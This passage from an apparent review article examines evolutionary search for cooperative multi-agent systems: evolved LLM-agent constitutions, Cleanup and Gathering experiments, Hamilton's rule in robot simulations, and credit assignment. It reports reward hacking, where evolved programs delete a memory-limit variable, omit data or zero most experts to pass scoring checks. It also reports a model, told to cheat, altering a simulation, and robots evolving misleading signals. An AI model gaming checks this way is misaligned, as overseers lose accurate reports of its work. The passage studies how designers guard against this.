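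Kumar and colleagues credit the islands with keeping the search from getting stuck. Three searches with a single island ended at 0.364, 0.536 and 0.255, and two with three islands ended at 0.577 and 0.530. In the search that ended at 0.255, messages and gifts made up 65 percent of the agents' actions, and the search stayed stuck there. But five searches are a small sample, and in the published algorithm a search with three islands also tests three new candidates per iteration instead of one. The extra candidates could explain the advantage without any benefit from separation or migration.

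### The evolved rules and their rivals

Kumar and colleagues compared the evolved constitution with three others, each over ten simulations. The first was the adversarial constitution. The second, based on principles from the AI company Anthropic, told agents to be helpful, harmless and honest. Anthropic's model Claude 4.5 Opus wrote the third in a single attempt.

| Constitution | Score | Productivity | Conflict | Productive actions | Social actions |
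|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0 | 26% | 100% | 37.5% | 10.2% |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 0.249 | 30% | 0% | 24.8% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude | 0.332 | 51% | 9% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0% | 84.1% | 0.9% |

Under the adversarial rules no agent survived. The formula gives these groups about −0.07, which the lower limit raises to 0. In the other three conditions two agents survived every time, and each score includes the same 0.1. This shared 0.1 makes the evolved rules' advantage look smaller, since their score is 2.2 times that of the helpful, harmless and honest rules but their productivity is three times as high.

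The gap between the evolved constitution and Claude's is harder to interpret. Kumar and colleagues write that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they print contains only the rules of the game and a statement that it has no explicit winner. It does not mention the score. The model that proposed mutations was given the score, productivity and conflict rate of each constitution it edited. It was also asked whether the rules were specific enough, whether their order was optimal and whether agents were wasting turns. Kumar and colleagues say the evolved constitution's strengths are specific rules in a strict order that waste few turns. Some of what they credit to evolution may therefore have come from the mutation prompt. As with the rules for the pool, drafts by the same model without selection would be a fairer comparison.

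Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the ranking depends on the weights. They recalculated the scores with 27 combinations of weights, and each time the evolved rules came first, the helpful, harmless and honest rules second and the adversarial rules last. But any positive weights would give this order, because the evolved rules match the helpful, harmless and honest rules in survival and conflict and beat them in productivity, and both beat the adversarial rules on all three measures. Repeating the search with other weights would be more informative, because it would show whether different rules evolve.

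Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The ten scores behind the 0.556 include the two from the search, which averaged 0.577, yet the published maximum of the ten is 0.570. The productivity figures contain a larger discrepancy. With one removal every ten turns, the agents have at most 60 + 50 + 40 + 30 = 180 turns between them, and the published rules let an agent gather one unit per turn. The projects need 300 units, so even if no agent spent a turn moving or depositing, the group could gather at most 60 percent of the material. The published figure for the evolved rules is 91 percent, so the simulation must have differed from its description. The ranking of the four constitutions can still be right, since all four presumably ran in the same simulation.

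All six agents followed the same instructions, as in the pool experiment, so the comparison did not test self-interest. The lack of conflict shows that the agents obeyed a rule against attacking, but no simulation included an agent with different instructions that could have benefited from the others' restraint.

### The price of a message

Kumar and colleagues regard the drop in communication as their most counterintuitive finding. In one 40-turn simulation under the evolved rules, the agents sent three messages. The proposed explanation is that agents with the same specific rules can predict each other, so they don't need to talk.

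A simpler explanation is that sending a message used up an agent's only action for the turn. An agent carrying wood could announce that it would deposit the wood or deposit it, but not both. Agents under the evolved rules took 3.4 times as many productive actions as agents under the helpful, harmless and honest rules, and completed 3.1 times as much of the projects. They got more done because they spent more of their time working. Each productive action achieved slightly less, whereas it should have achieved more if predictability had made the work itself more efficient. This comparison is rough, because gathering depletes the resources and later units may be harder to find.

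The search also suggests that cutting messages and gifts was not the main improvement. The largest jump in productivity, from 31 to 83 percent, came while agents still spent a quarter of their actions on them. Productivity rose another 12 points as that share fell to almost nothing.

Niranjani and colleagues later ran the same seven rules on the grid for 80 turns and let agents send a message and act in the same turn. Groups with the rules completed about 92 percent of the projects, compared with about 62 percent for groups without a constitution, so the rules still helped even though silence no longer freed up turns. In a trading game where agents could also send messages in addition to their main action, the same search method produced a rule that agents should broadcast their needs and surpluses every round.

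Experiments often find that agents cooperate more when they can send free messages. In a stag hunt game, everyone does best if all cooperate, but those who cooperate lose out if others don't. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that one-word messages raised cooperation in this game from 0 to 96.7 percent in groups of four different language models. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), public messages raised average cooperation from 59 to 92 percent. Private messages alone raised it only to 70 percent, and among agents running Google's Gemini they lowered it from 55.5 to 31.5 percent.

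Whether messages help can also depend on the objective. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* tested a four-player game in which agents either harvest apples or clean up so that apples keep growing. In a group of one deceptive agent and three benevolent ones, messages raised the deceiver's payoff per round from 3.76 to 7.13 and lowered each of the others' from 2.14 to 1.38. The group's total rose from 10.18 to 11.27, so messages would be an improvement if the objective were total welfare, but a loss if it were the welfare of the worst-off. In mixed groups of neutral and benevolent agents, messages lowered the total because the agents agreed on too much cleaning and left apples unpicked.

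### Cleanup and Gathering

Two larger grid games allow a direct comparison of objectives. Both are *sequential social dilemmas*, in which agents cooperate or defect through their actions over many steps rather than in a single choice. Víctor Gallego used them in two 2026 studies, with episodes of 1,000 steps.

In Gathering, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect, and a collected apple grows back after 25 steps. An agent can also fire a beam at others, and two hits remove the target for 25 steps. Agents can share the apples or try to drive rivals away, but fighting takes time they could spend collecting.

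Cleanup is a public goods game. Apples grow in an orchard only while a nearby river is clean enough, and waste keeps accumulating in the river. An agent can fire a cleaning beam to remove waste, which benefits everyone who picks apples, but it loses 1 reward each time. A selfish agent would therefore leave the cleaning to others. An agent can also fire a penalty beam, losing 1 reward itself, to take 50 from another agent and remove that agent from the game for 25 steps.

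Gallego describes the outcome with four social metrics. If Rᵢ is the total reward of agent i, N the number of agents and H the number of steps, then

efficiency = (R₁ + … + R_N) / H

equality = 1 − Σ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N × ΣRᵢ)

where the upper sum runs over all pairs of agents. Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect rewards, so it is low if the apples run out early. Peace is the average number of agents that the beams have not put out of action.

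Equality would be a dangerous objective by itself because it equals 1 even when all agents do equally badly. This happened in one run where GEPA, the optimizer from the previous section, was improving prompts for the worst-off agent. Every agent cleaned and none picked apples, equality was 1.00, and efficiency was −2.87. Equality can also fall far below zero when the total reward is small and some agents make losses, because the formula then divides by a small number.

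### One reward, two opposite errors

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) kept the objective fixed and changed only the information given with it. A language model wrote a Python program that controlled all ten agents. The model revised the program three times, each time after receiving the current program and its results from five random starting conditions. In one version of the experiment, the model saw only the average reward per agent. In the other, it also saw the four social metrics and their definitions. The stated goal in both prompts was to maximize the reward per agent, with no instruction to pursue fairness or peace.

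| Game and model | Efficiency with reward only | Efficiency with reward and metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.79 (1.16 to 2.57) | 2.75 (1.44 to 3.49) |
| Cleanup, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.14 (1.04 to 1.32) | 1.37 (1.16 to 1.73) |
| Gathering, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.58 (4.48 to 4.63) | 4.59 (4.50 to 4.65) |
| Gathering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.47 (3.39 to 3.56) | 3.53 (1.60 to 4.58) |

The metrics raised Gemini's average efficiency in Cleanup by 54 percent and made almost no difference in Gathering. Gallego explains this with *feedback aliasing*, in which two opposite errors can produce the same number. In Cleanup, the total reward first rises and then falls as more agents clean. Suppose three cleaners would be best. A program with one cleaner and a program with six might then both earn an average of 150 per agent. The first needs more cleaners and the second needs fewer, but the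 average doesn't show which change to make.

The other metrics can distinguish too few cleaners from too many. Sustainability is low when there are too few, because waste stops the apples from growing. Equality is low when there are too many, because a large group gives up reward to clean while a few agents pick the apples. According to Gallego, Gathering has no such ambiguity because the main problem is agents getting in each other's way, and any reduction in overlap raises the reward.

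The programs fit this explanation. In a typical Cleanup program from the condition with metrics, the number of cleaners grew with the amount of waste. A program from the other condition let only four of the ten agents clean, each only when waste rose above its own fixed level, so it could not respond when pollution overwhelmed those four.

Efficiency is the average reward in other units, so it cannot be the metric that helped. With ten agents and 1,000 steps, efficiency is the average reward divided by 100, so an average reward of 275 is an efficiency of 2.75. If the explanation is right, the useful information came from sustainability and equality. Gallego did not test the metrics one at a time, so this is an inference from the results and the code.

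The size of the effect is also uncertain. Each average comes from three independent runs, and the ranges for Gemini in Cleanup overlap widely. When Gallego later used the version with metrics as the starting point for another study, Gemini's programs in Cleanup averaged only 1.93, though the settings may have differed. In a separate test, Gallego instructed a model to cheat, and it found ways to alter the simulation itself, but there was no sign of such cheating in the main experiment.

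If the metrics help, they do so through the mutation operator. Axelrod's blind mutations could not have used them, but a language model can read a diagnosis and choose its next change accordingly. The designer of such a search therefore influences the outcome by choosing what the model is shown as well as what the evaluator scores.

### Total output or the worst-off agent

*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), a second study, varied the objective. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 could now rewrite most of the procedure: the prompt, the feedback, the library of helper functions and the number of revisions. It could not change the simulator or the scoring. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6, still wrote the program that all agents ran. The coding agent's goal was to maximize efficiency in half of the Cleanup runs and the return of the worst-off agent in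 the other half. There were two runs for each combination of model and objective.

| Model and objective in Cleanup | Efficiency | Equality | Return of the worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, total output | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini, worst-off agent | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Sonnet, total output | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Sonnet, worst-off agent | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

With Gemini, the two objectives led to almost the same average return but very different distributions. Under one objective, efficiency was 3.20, meaning an average return of 320 per agent, but the worst-off agent lost 211. Under the other, the average was 316 and the worst-off agent got 290. The difference of about 1 percent in average return is too small to mean much with two runs per objective.

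The best program for total output assigned cleaning to the lowest-numbered agents. It used more cleaners when there was more waste, but always added them in the same order, so agent 0 cleaned throughout the episode and rarely got to pick apples. The objective did not penalize this, because the total is the same whichever agents do the cleaning.

The best program for the worst-off agent rotated the work. It gave each agent a position,

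position = (agent number + number of completed 50-step shifts) mod 10

and the agents in positions 1, 4 and 8 cleaned. Agent 0 starts in position 0 and picks apples, moves to position 1 after 50 steps and cleans, then picks apples again for two shifts. An episode has 20 shifts, and every agent cleans in six of them. Three agents are on duty at any time, so rotation takes no more cleaning than a fixed team of three would. Its main cost is the time agents spend walking between the river and the orchard. This is why fairness was so cheap in this game. It would cost more if some agents were much better at cleaning than others, or if changing places took longer.

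All four runs that optimized for the worst-off agent produced an explicit fairness mechanism, while none of the four that optimized for total output did. Three of the mechanisms were rotations. In the other, from a run with Sonnet, all ten agents switched to cleaning when the share of waste rose above 22 percent and went back to collecting apples when it fell below 8 percent.

Gallego stresses that the coding agent's instructions never mentioned rotation and gave the same advice under both objectives. But the instructions did define the worst-off measure and connect it to Rawls's idea of justice. A capable language model could infer from that definition alone that the agents should take turns. The result is therefore good evidence that the choice of objective changed the strategies, but weaker evidence that the coding agent discovered rotation through trial and error.

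For Sonnet, the weaker of the two models in Cleanup, pursuing fairness lowered efficiency by 18 percent, from 3.12 to 2.57, while the worst-off agent's return rose from −196 to 179. The lower figure comes from two runs. The program with rotation reached an efficiency of 2.93 and a worst-off return of 154. The program in which everyone cleaned at the same time must have reached an efficiency of only about 2.2, but its worst-off agent got 200. A designer who wants the highest minimum would choose the second program, even though it gives up about a quarter of the group's efficiency to raise the worst-off agent's return by 46.

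The much smaller model Gemma 4 26B showed the opposite pattern. When the coding agent pursued total output with this model, efficiency was 0.87. When it pursued the welfare of the worst-off agent, efficiency was 1.71, and the worst-off agent's return was 137 instead of −371. The search for total output missed programs that would have nearly doubled its own score. Gallego suggests that the fairness objective forced the coding agent to supply a clear division of labor, which the small model needed. Each objective had only one run, so luck could also explain much of the difference.

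Such a failure is easier to understand because these searches keep a single line of descent rather than a population. In the first study, the model revised one program three times. In the second, the coding agent kept only the best version of the procedure, built every new version on it and reverted any change that did not raise the score. Over 12 runs it kept 47 changes and rejected 46. It had a record of its earlier attempts, but no islands or grid in which a different approach could develop while its score was still low.

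The worst-off agent's return was also a noisy measure, because it depends on whichever agent does worst. One unchanged procedure scored 295 on one set of starting conditions and 100 on another. The coding agent responded by raising the number of starting conditions per test from 5 to 8 and then to 12. Gallego calls the starting conditions for the final scores "held-out" because the model that wrote the programs got no feedback from them. But the coding agent used those scores to decide which changes to keep, so they are probably somewhat too high. This bias could matter for the difference between 3.20 and 3.16, but hardly for the one between −211 and 290.

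Gallego tested Gathering, with four agents, only under the objective of total output, because that objective already led to nearly equal returns. Equality was 0.98 with Gemini and 0.96 with Sonnet, and the worst-off agents got 582 and 576, against an average of about 625. The programs divided the grid into territories, and each agent collected the apples in its own. No agent in this game has to do work that brings it no reward, so the most productive arrangement is also nearly equal.

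Gallego notes that giving all agents the same program turns the dilemma into a scheduling problem. No agent in these experiments could choose to skip its cleaning shifts while the other nine kept theirs.

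## Whether the individual or the team is rewarded

All the agents in Gallego's experiments ran the same program, so nobody had to decide which of them deserved credit for a good result. When members of a team follow different strategies, the designer must choose a *level of selection*. The search can compare individuals across all teams and copy the most successful, or it can compare whole teams and copy every member of the best ones.

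Two groups in the six-agent pool game, with a multiplier of 1.5, show how much this matters.

| Group | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five contributors, one free-rider | 12.5 | 22.5 | 85 |
| One contributor, five free-riders | 2.5 | 12.5 | 65 |

Within each group, a free-rider earns 10 tokens more than a contributor, but the group with more contributors earns 20 tokens more in total than the other. *The cancellation effect at the group level* calls this opposition the defining characteristic of group selection models. Contributors make up half of these twelve agents and receive 65 of the 150 tokens. Their share of the population falls to 43 percent if individuals reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, but rises to 83 percent if the search copies the whole of the better group.

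### Robots that push tokens

The outcome also depends on whether teammates share a strategy. In *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) varied both factors in simulations of small two-wheeled robots. Each team had ten robots, either clones or with different genomes, that pushed tokens towards a white wall. A small neural network with evolved connection weights controlled each robot. Under individual selection, a robot's chance of reproducing was proportional to its own points, whatever team it came from. Under team selection, the whole team's points counted. They ran each combination 20 times independently, with 100 teams and 300 generations per run.

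A robot could push a small token by itself and earned 1 point for doing so. Pushing a large token took two robots and earned 1 point for each of the ten team members, whether or not they had helped. The researchers tested small tokens alone, large tokens alone, and a mixture of six small and four large ones.

| Team and selection | Small tokens | Large tokens | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones, either level | Good | Best | Best, with a preference for large tokens |
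| Mixed team, individual selection | Best | Worse than clones | Worse than clones, with a preference for small tokens |
| Mixed team, team selection | Worst | Worse than clones | Worse than clones, with a preference for large tokens |

When the arena contains both small and large tokens, a robot that pushes a small one earns a point only for itself. Two robots that move a large one earn a point for each of the ten robots on the team, ten points in total, so they gain no advantage over the eight that didn't help.

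To check that this was the cause, the researchers evolved mixed teams under individual selection but gave 5 points to each of the two robots that moved a large token and nothing to the others, so the token was still worth 10 points to the team. After 300 generations, the robots collected a higher proportion of the large tokens than of the small ones. The researchers then went back to giving everyone 1 point, and by generation 500 the preference had reversed and the team's performance had dropped. Some robots still moved large tokens, probably because their simple networks could not reliably tell the two sizes apart.

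Clones performed equally well whether selection acted on individuals or teams, since the same genome reproduces whichever team member gets the credit. In mixed teams, team selection worked slowly even when the task needed no cooperation, because a good genome could be held back by a bad team and a bad one could benefit from a good team.

Mixed teams under individual selection did best with small tokens, but only because they included 1,000 different genomes per generation, compared with 100 for the clone teams. The advantage disappeared when the researchers equalized these numbers. With large tokens, mixed teams still did worse than clones, even when only the robots that did the work got points. Waibel and colleagues suggest that coordination is harder for a robot with nine different partners that change every generation than for one whose partners are copies of itself. They recommend clones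 when it is unclear how much cooperation a task needs, but none of their tasks rewarded specialization, which might favor mixed teams.

### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when natural selection favors *altruism*, behavior that helps others at a cost to the individual. It spreads when

r × b > c

where c is the cost to the altruist, b is the total benefit to the recipients, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more similar the recipients are to the altruist than random members of the population are. It is 1 among clones and 0 in randomly formed groups. The rule applies to any strategies that spread by copying, whether or not they consist of genes.

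In the six-agent pool, a full contribution costs an agent a net 7.5 tokens (c) and gives the other five a total of 12.5 (b). Contribution spreads if r is greater than 7.5/12.5 = 0.6. Suppose the designer draws strategies at random from a large population and fills each group with copies of them.

| Composition of the group | r | r × b − c |
|---|---|---|
| Six copies of one strategy | 1 | +5 |
| Five copies of one and one of another | 0.67 | +0.83 |
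| Four copies of one and two of another | 0.47 | −1.67 |
| Six strategies drawn separately | 0 | −7.5 |

In a group of six where five agents share a strategy and one uses another, 20 of the 30 ways to pick an agent and then a partner give two copies of the same strategy, so r is 20/30. The top row is shared-rule search, and the bottom row is competitive selection in random groups. In this game, cooperation can survive with at most one agent in six using a different strategy from the rest.

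*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested the rule with simulated robots. Groups of eight robots searched for eight food items. A robot that brought one to the wall could keep the reward, worth c, or give it up so that the other seven robots shared a reward of b. One output of its neural network determined which it did. The researchers set relatedness by varying the number of clones in each group. For example, seven copies of one genome and one of another gave a relatedness of 0.75. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of c to b, and for each of the 25 combinations they evolved 20 populations of 200 groups for 500 generations.

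Altruism evolved whenever r was greater than c/b, and selfishness whenever it was smaller. When the two were equal, the robots gave up about half of the rewards on average, the same as at the start. Selection favored neither behavior there, so the level of altruism changed at random, and the populations differed from each other about ten times as much as in the other treatments.

Hamilton's original derivation assumes, among other things, that each gene has only a small effect. The rule still held for the robots, even though more than 40 percent of test mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by over a quarter. But the experiment kept the convenient property that a shared food item was always worth the same, no matter what the other robots did. In the 2009 experiment, by contrast, help with a large token is worthless unless a second robot helps too.

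High relatedness is less effective when cooperation requires coordination. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* simulated a stag hunt, in which catching a stag takes two agents and each can hunt hares alone. When every agent had a clone as its partner and the population started with hare hunters, cooperation evolved in only 4 of 30 runs. Clones have no conflict of interest, but they still have to evolve the ability to coordinate. When one agent can help another without coordinating, relatedness can be decisive. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots paired with clones evolved high rates of helping, while robots paired with unrelated partners helped less often than they would have by accident. The result was the same in all ten simulations of each kind.

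### Honest and misleading signals

Communication creates a similar conflict when information helps competitors. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) placed ten robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. A robot gained a point for each 50-millisecond step at the food and lost one for each step at the poison. Robots could also emit blue light that others could see. Emitting it did not directly lower a robot's score, but only eight robots fitted around the food, so a robot that attracted others could lose its place.

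The researchers evolved 100 colonies for 500 generations, with 20 runs for each combination of relatedness and selection. Individual selection kept the best 200 of the 1,000 robots, and colony selection kept all the robots from the best 20 colonies. In control runs, the blue lights were off.

| Robots in a colony | Selection | Signals that evolved | Performance compared with no lights |
|---|---|---|---|
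| Clones | Colony | Honest | Higher |
| Clones | Individual | Honest | Higher |
| Unrelated | Colony | Honest | Higher |
| Unrelated | Individual | Misleading | Lower |

When the robots in a colony were clones and selection acted on whole colonies, they evolved to light up near the food in 12 runs and near the poison in 8. Other robots approached the light in all 12 runs where it marked food and avoided it in seven of the eight where it marked poison. Colonies that marked food scored higher on average (259.6 versus 197.0), but no colony that marked poison switched during the last 200 generations. A robot that changed its signal would have misled teammates that still responded in the old way. Rewarding the colony therefore led to honest signals but did not ensure that the best signal evolved.

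Unrelated robots under individual selection emitted blue light away from the food, but in 17 of 20 runs robots were still attracted to the light. Floreano and colleagues propose that this attraction began by accident. In early generations the robots emitted light at random, and because they gathered at the food, there was more light there. Robots that approached the light found food sooner. Once most robots did this, a robot could reduce the crowd at the food by emitting light elsewhere. The researchers call these signals "deceptive", but the word describes their effect and implies no intention, since the controllers had only 30 connections.

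Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) studied this combination more closely in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. When they forced robots to emit light at random, the light remained a useful guide to the food. When light emission could evolve, its information content peaked at generation 16, then fell sharply but never to zero as robots stopped lighting up near the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5 percent of robots never emitted light near the food, while 11.2 percent emitted it there more than half the time.

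Mitri and colleagues attribute the incomplete suppression to weakening selection and continued mutation. As the light became less informative, other robots responded less to it, so a robot that still lit up near the food lost little by doing so, and new mutations kept some of the behavior in the population. Reducing the mutation rate a hundredfold lowered light emission near the food from 12 to 8 percent, but the light was as informative as before because the robots had also become better foragers and more of them were at the food. A designer who sees some honest signals in a population should therefore not assume that selection favors honesty.

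### Credit within a team

When the members of a team have different jobs, they can't all behave alike, and the designer needs to know what each one contributed. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shared return does not show which agent's action produced the outcome. An idle member gets the same credit as one that did the work. In a large team, random changes in the other members' behavior can also hide a real improvement by one member.

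The *difference evaluation* credits each agent with what the team would lose without it:

Dᵢ = G(all) − G(all without i)

where G is the team's score. Suppose that three agents cover two sites, each worth 1 point however many agents are there.

| Agent | Site | Shared score | Own observations | Team score without this agent | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
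| 3 | B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agents 1 and 2 duplicate each other, so removing either one doesn't lower the team's score. This can't be seen from the shared score or from the agents' own observations. If agent 1 moves to site C, which is uncovered, the team's score rises from 2 to 3 and agent 1's D rises from 0 to 1. Any change by a single agent changes the team's score and that agent's D by the same amount, because the team's score without the agent doesn't depend on what the agent does. But if both duplicates move to C, they leave site A uncovered, so the team still scores 2 and each of them still has a D of 0.

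"Without i" can also mean replacing the agent's action with a fixed default. In the pool game, if the default is keeping all tokens, a full contribution adds 15 tokens to the group's payoffs and costs the contributor 10. A contributor's D is therefore 5 and a free-rider's is 0, whatever the others do. A search that selects on D would spread contribution even in random groups, although free-riders would still earn more tokens.

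*Efficient Evaluation Functions for Evolving Coordination* (Agogino and Tumer, 2008) tested this idea with simulated rovers that observed points of interest. Only the closest rover's observation of each point counted towards the team's score. Each rover had its own population of ten neural networks. Every 15 steps, it chose a network, usually the best one, mutated it and used it for the next 15 steps. It then scored that network and deleted the worst one in the population. The paper compared three kinds of fitness: the team's score, the value of a rover's own observations, and D.

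Rovers selected on D did best. When rovers were selected on the team's score, each rover's own effect was hard to detect among those of 29 others. When they were selected on their own observations, they crowded around the same valuable points, and the team's score fell after an initial rise. The advantage of D grew as the researchers increased the team to 70 rovers. D also kept its advantage when rovers could detect each other only within 4 units in a world 75 units wide.

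The paper reports an improvement of up to 400 percent over rewarding the team's score, but this figure compares how much each method gained over rovers with random controllers. In the main experiments with 30 rovers, the graphs of total scores run only from 800 to 1,300, so the totals differed much less.

Calculating D requires knowing how the team would have done without the agent. In a simulation, the evaluator can sometimes compute this directly, as Agogino and Tumer did using the second-closest rover to each point. Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues note in *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions* that calculating D is often difficult when the team's objective is unknown or agents lack information about the whole system, and they propose local estimates instead.

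### Cooperative coevolution

Each rover evolved in a separate population but had to work with the others. Potter and De Jong developed this approach, called *cooperative coevolution*, in the 1990s. The designer splits a problem into parts and gives each part its own population. To score a candidate, the evaluator combines it with candidates from the other populations. Waibel and colleagues compare this to the coevolution of several species and point out that the designer has to solve part of the problem in advance by deciding how to divide it.

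The method tends to favor candidates that do fairly well with many partners over those that do very well with the right one. Suppose two robots carry a load, and one population evolves the front robot and another the rear robot. Each robot can lift, push high or push low. The team scores 10 if both robots lift, 7 if both push, whether high or low, and 0 if one lifts while the other pushes. If all three actions are equally common, lifting scores about 3.3 on average and either way of pushing scores about 4.7. Both populations therefore move towards pushing, although the team would score more if both robots lifted. Researchers call this relative overgeneralization. Scoring each candidate with the best partner found so far can help, but only if the search has already found a partner that lifts. The problem does not arise in a team of clones, because a lifting robot always has a lifting partner.

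Better credit assignment doesn't always make a better team. In *Characterizing Behavioral Policy Differentiation under Aggregation and Credit Assignment*, Rodriquez and Ghawaly (2026) coevolved teams of three neural networks that jointly controlled one simulated system, such as a cart balancing a pole. Each network's fitness was either the team's score or how much that score changed when the network was removed. They ran each condition 50 times.

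In the pole-balancing task, when the team averaged its members' outputs, the difference-based fitness raised the rate at which two members chose different actions from 42 to 52 percent. The median score barely changed, at 496.9 out of a possible 500 compared with 498.0 for shared credit. In a task where a jointed arm must swing upwards, the median score fell from −89.8 to −106.5. Shared credit already solved the pole-balancing task almost perfectly, and a shared score contains much less noise with three members than with 30. Rodriquez and Ghawaly also caution that members can become more distinct in ways that don't help with the task.

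Language-model teams have the same credit problem, but their members' behavior is easier to inspect. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?*, evolved written skills for teams of two agents, one of which retrieved evidence while the other answered questions. An earlier method, MASkills, judges each run separately, so a harmful skill that is active in a successful run can get credit for the success. The new method, GRSE, runs the team four times on the same question with the same skills and has a language model compare the runs. Each run's reward counts relative to the group:

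advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

If one run succeeds with a reward of 1 and three fail with 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful run has an advantage of +1.73, and each failed run has −0.58. In one example of this pattern, the answering agent wrongly reported three times that the information was missing. Comparing the runs showed that it had responded correctly to what it received and that the retrieving agent's search query had made the difference, so GRSE wrote a new skill for the retrieving agent.

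When the researchers planted harmful skills at the start, GRSE identified all of them and reached the score of a team that started without them. MASkills misjudged two and ended below its starting score. On ordinary tasks, GRSE gained up to 6.7 points over MASkills on questions that require combining several pieces of evidence. But GRSE runs the team four times per question and MASkills runs it once, so some of this gain may come from more data. The comparison is also weaker evidence than a difference evaluation, because a language model judges what caused the outcome and no run removes the skill in question. GRSE tests each agent's revised skills with its teammate unchanged and rejects them if the team's score falls by more than a set amount.

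Credit also affects which agents get the chance to improve. *EVOCHAMBER* (2026) evolves a pool of language-model agents and assembles a team for each task. Only one place goes to the current best performer, and the other places are filled by different rules. If the three agents with the best records were always chosen, the rest would never take part and so would gain no experience.

### Evolving the agents' own rewards

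A designer can also let agents pursue their own rewards and use evolution to shape what they find rewarding. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) tried this with Cleanup and with Harvest, a game where apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby. In their version of Cleanup, cleaning the river took time but did not subtract from an agent's reward.

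Each episode had five players from a population of 50. A player learned through trial and error, and its total reward was

total reward = reward from the game + social reward

A small neural network calculated the social reward from the recent rewards of all five players. For example, it could increase a player's reward when others collected apples, or reduce it when the player had more than they did. Learning changed the player's behavior within its lifetime, and evolution changed the network's weights.

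| Reward network | Choice of partners | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 total reward in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| One per player, selected on the player's return | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| None | Similar cooperativeness | Same as with random partners |
| One per player, selected on the player's return | Similar cooperativeness | High in both games |
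| The same for all five, selected on the group's return | Random | High in both games |

When each player had its own network and met random partners, the networks evolved selfishly, which is consistent with Hamilton's rule for unrelated agents. Matching players by cooperativeness changed this, because players that helped others mostly met players that did the same. In Cleanup, the program ranked players by how much they had cleaned in the previous episode. Players could not fake this ranking, so the condition favors cooperation more than most real settings do.

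Sharing one reward network removed the need for such a ranking. The reward networks evolved in a separate population, and all five players in an episode received the same one. The players' learned behavior still spread according to their individual returns, while each reward network spread according to the total return of the group that used it. These groups did as well as groups whose social reward earlier researchers had designed by hand.

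Different networks evolved in the two games. In Cleanup, it was enough for players to find other players' rewards rewarding. Harvest produced a more complex network with two large weights of opposite sign, perhaps because players also had to keep each other from taking too many apples.

With its two levels, the experiment combines competition between players with a search for shared rules. Players competed through their behavior, but no player could enter an episode with a more selfish reward network than its partners. The experiment shows that group selection can find social rewards that make self-interested learners cooperate, but it does not show whether those rewards would survive if each player could inherit its own reward network. Wang and colleagues also gave every player exact knowledge of the others' rewards, and they suggest trying noisy or deceptive signals next.

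## How limits against cheating are set and enforced

Rewarding agents as a team removes the benefit of free-riding, but a strategy can still raise the team's score by cheating. To prevent this, a designer sets limits, which can act at five points.

| Where the limit acts | What it stops | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the search may edit | Changes to the game, the scoring or other protected code | Good ideas that need such changes | Cheating within the editable part |
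| What agents may do | Actions that the simulation does not offer | Legitimate uses of those actions | Harmful uses of the remaining actions |
| What the evaluator checks | Violations that the designer thought to measure | Near misses, and honest behavior that resembles a violation | Violations that the check misses |
| Which candidates may become parents | The spread of a cheat once it has appeared | Computing time and candidates worth repairing | Cheats that pass the check |
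| What agents may do to a cheater | Cheating that other agents can see | The punishers' own resources | Cooperators who leave the punishing to others |

### What the search may edit

The simplest protection is to put the limit outside the editable block, where the language model's patches cannot change it. If the model may return a whole new file instead, it can change anything in the file. Cheng and colleagues found that full rewrites made cheating more frequent and harder to notice. One rewritten program deleted the variable that held a memory limit, caught the resulting error and kept running. Another cut the cost of a data transfer by 90 percent by leaving out some of the data.

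Patches keep each new program close to its parent, so the search may never reach a solution with a different structure. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with patches. They would allow full rewrites only when the search needs more variety, and only after removing from the file all code that doesn't need to change.

Patches also can't prevent cheating inside the editable block. One task was to spread the parts of a language model, called experts, over several processors. One program achieved an excellent balance by giving 97 percent of the experts zero weight. The search was supposed to assign the experts, so no edit restriction could have ruled this out. The researchers added a check that every expert gets at least one copy.

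The ways a strategy can cheat also depend on its form. Evolved code can interfere with the simulation while it runs, as happened when Gallego instructed a model to cheat. An evolved constitution is only added to the agents' instructions, so they can still choose only among the actions that the simulation offers.

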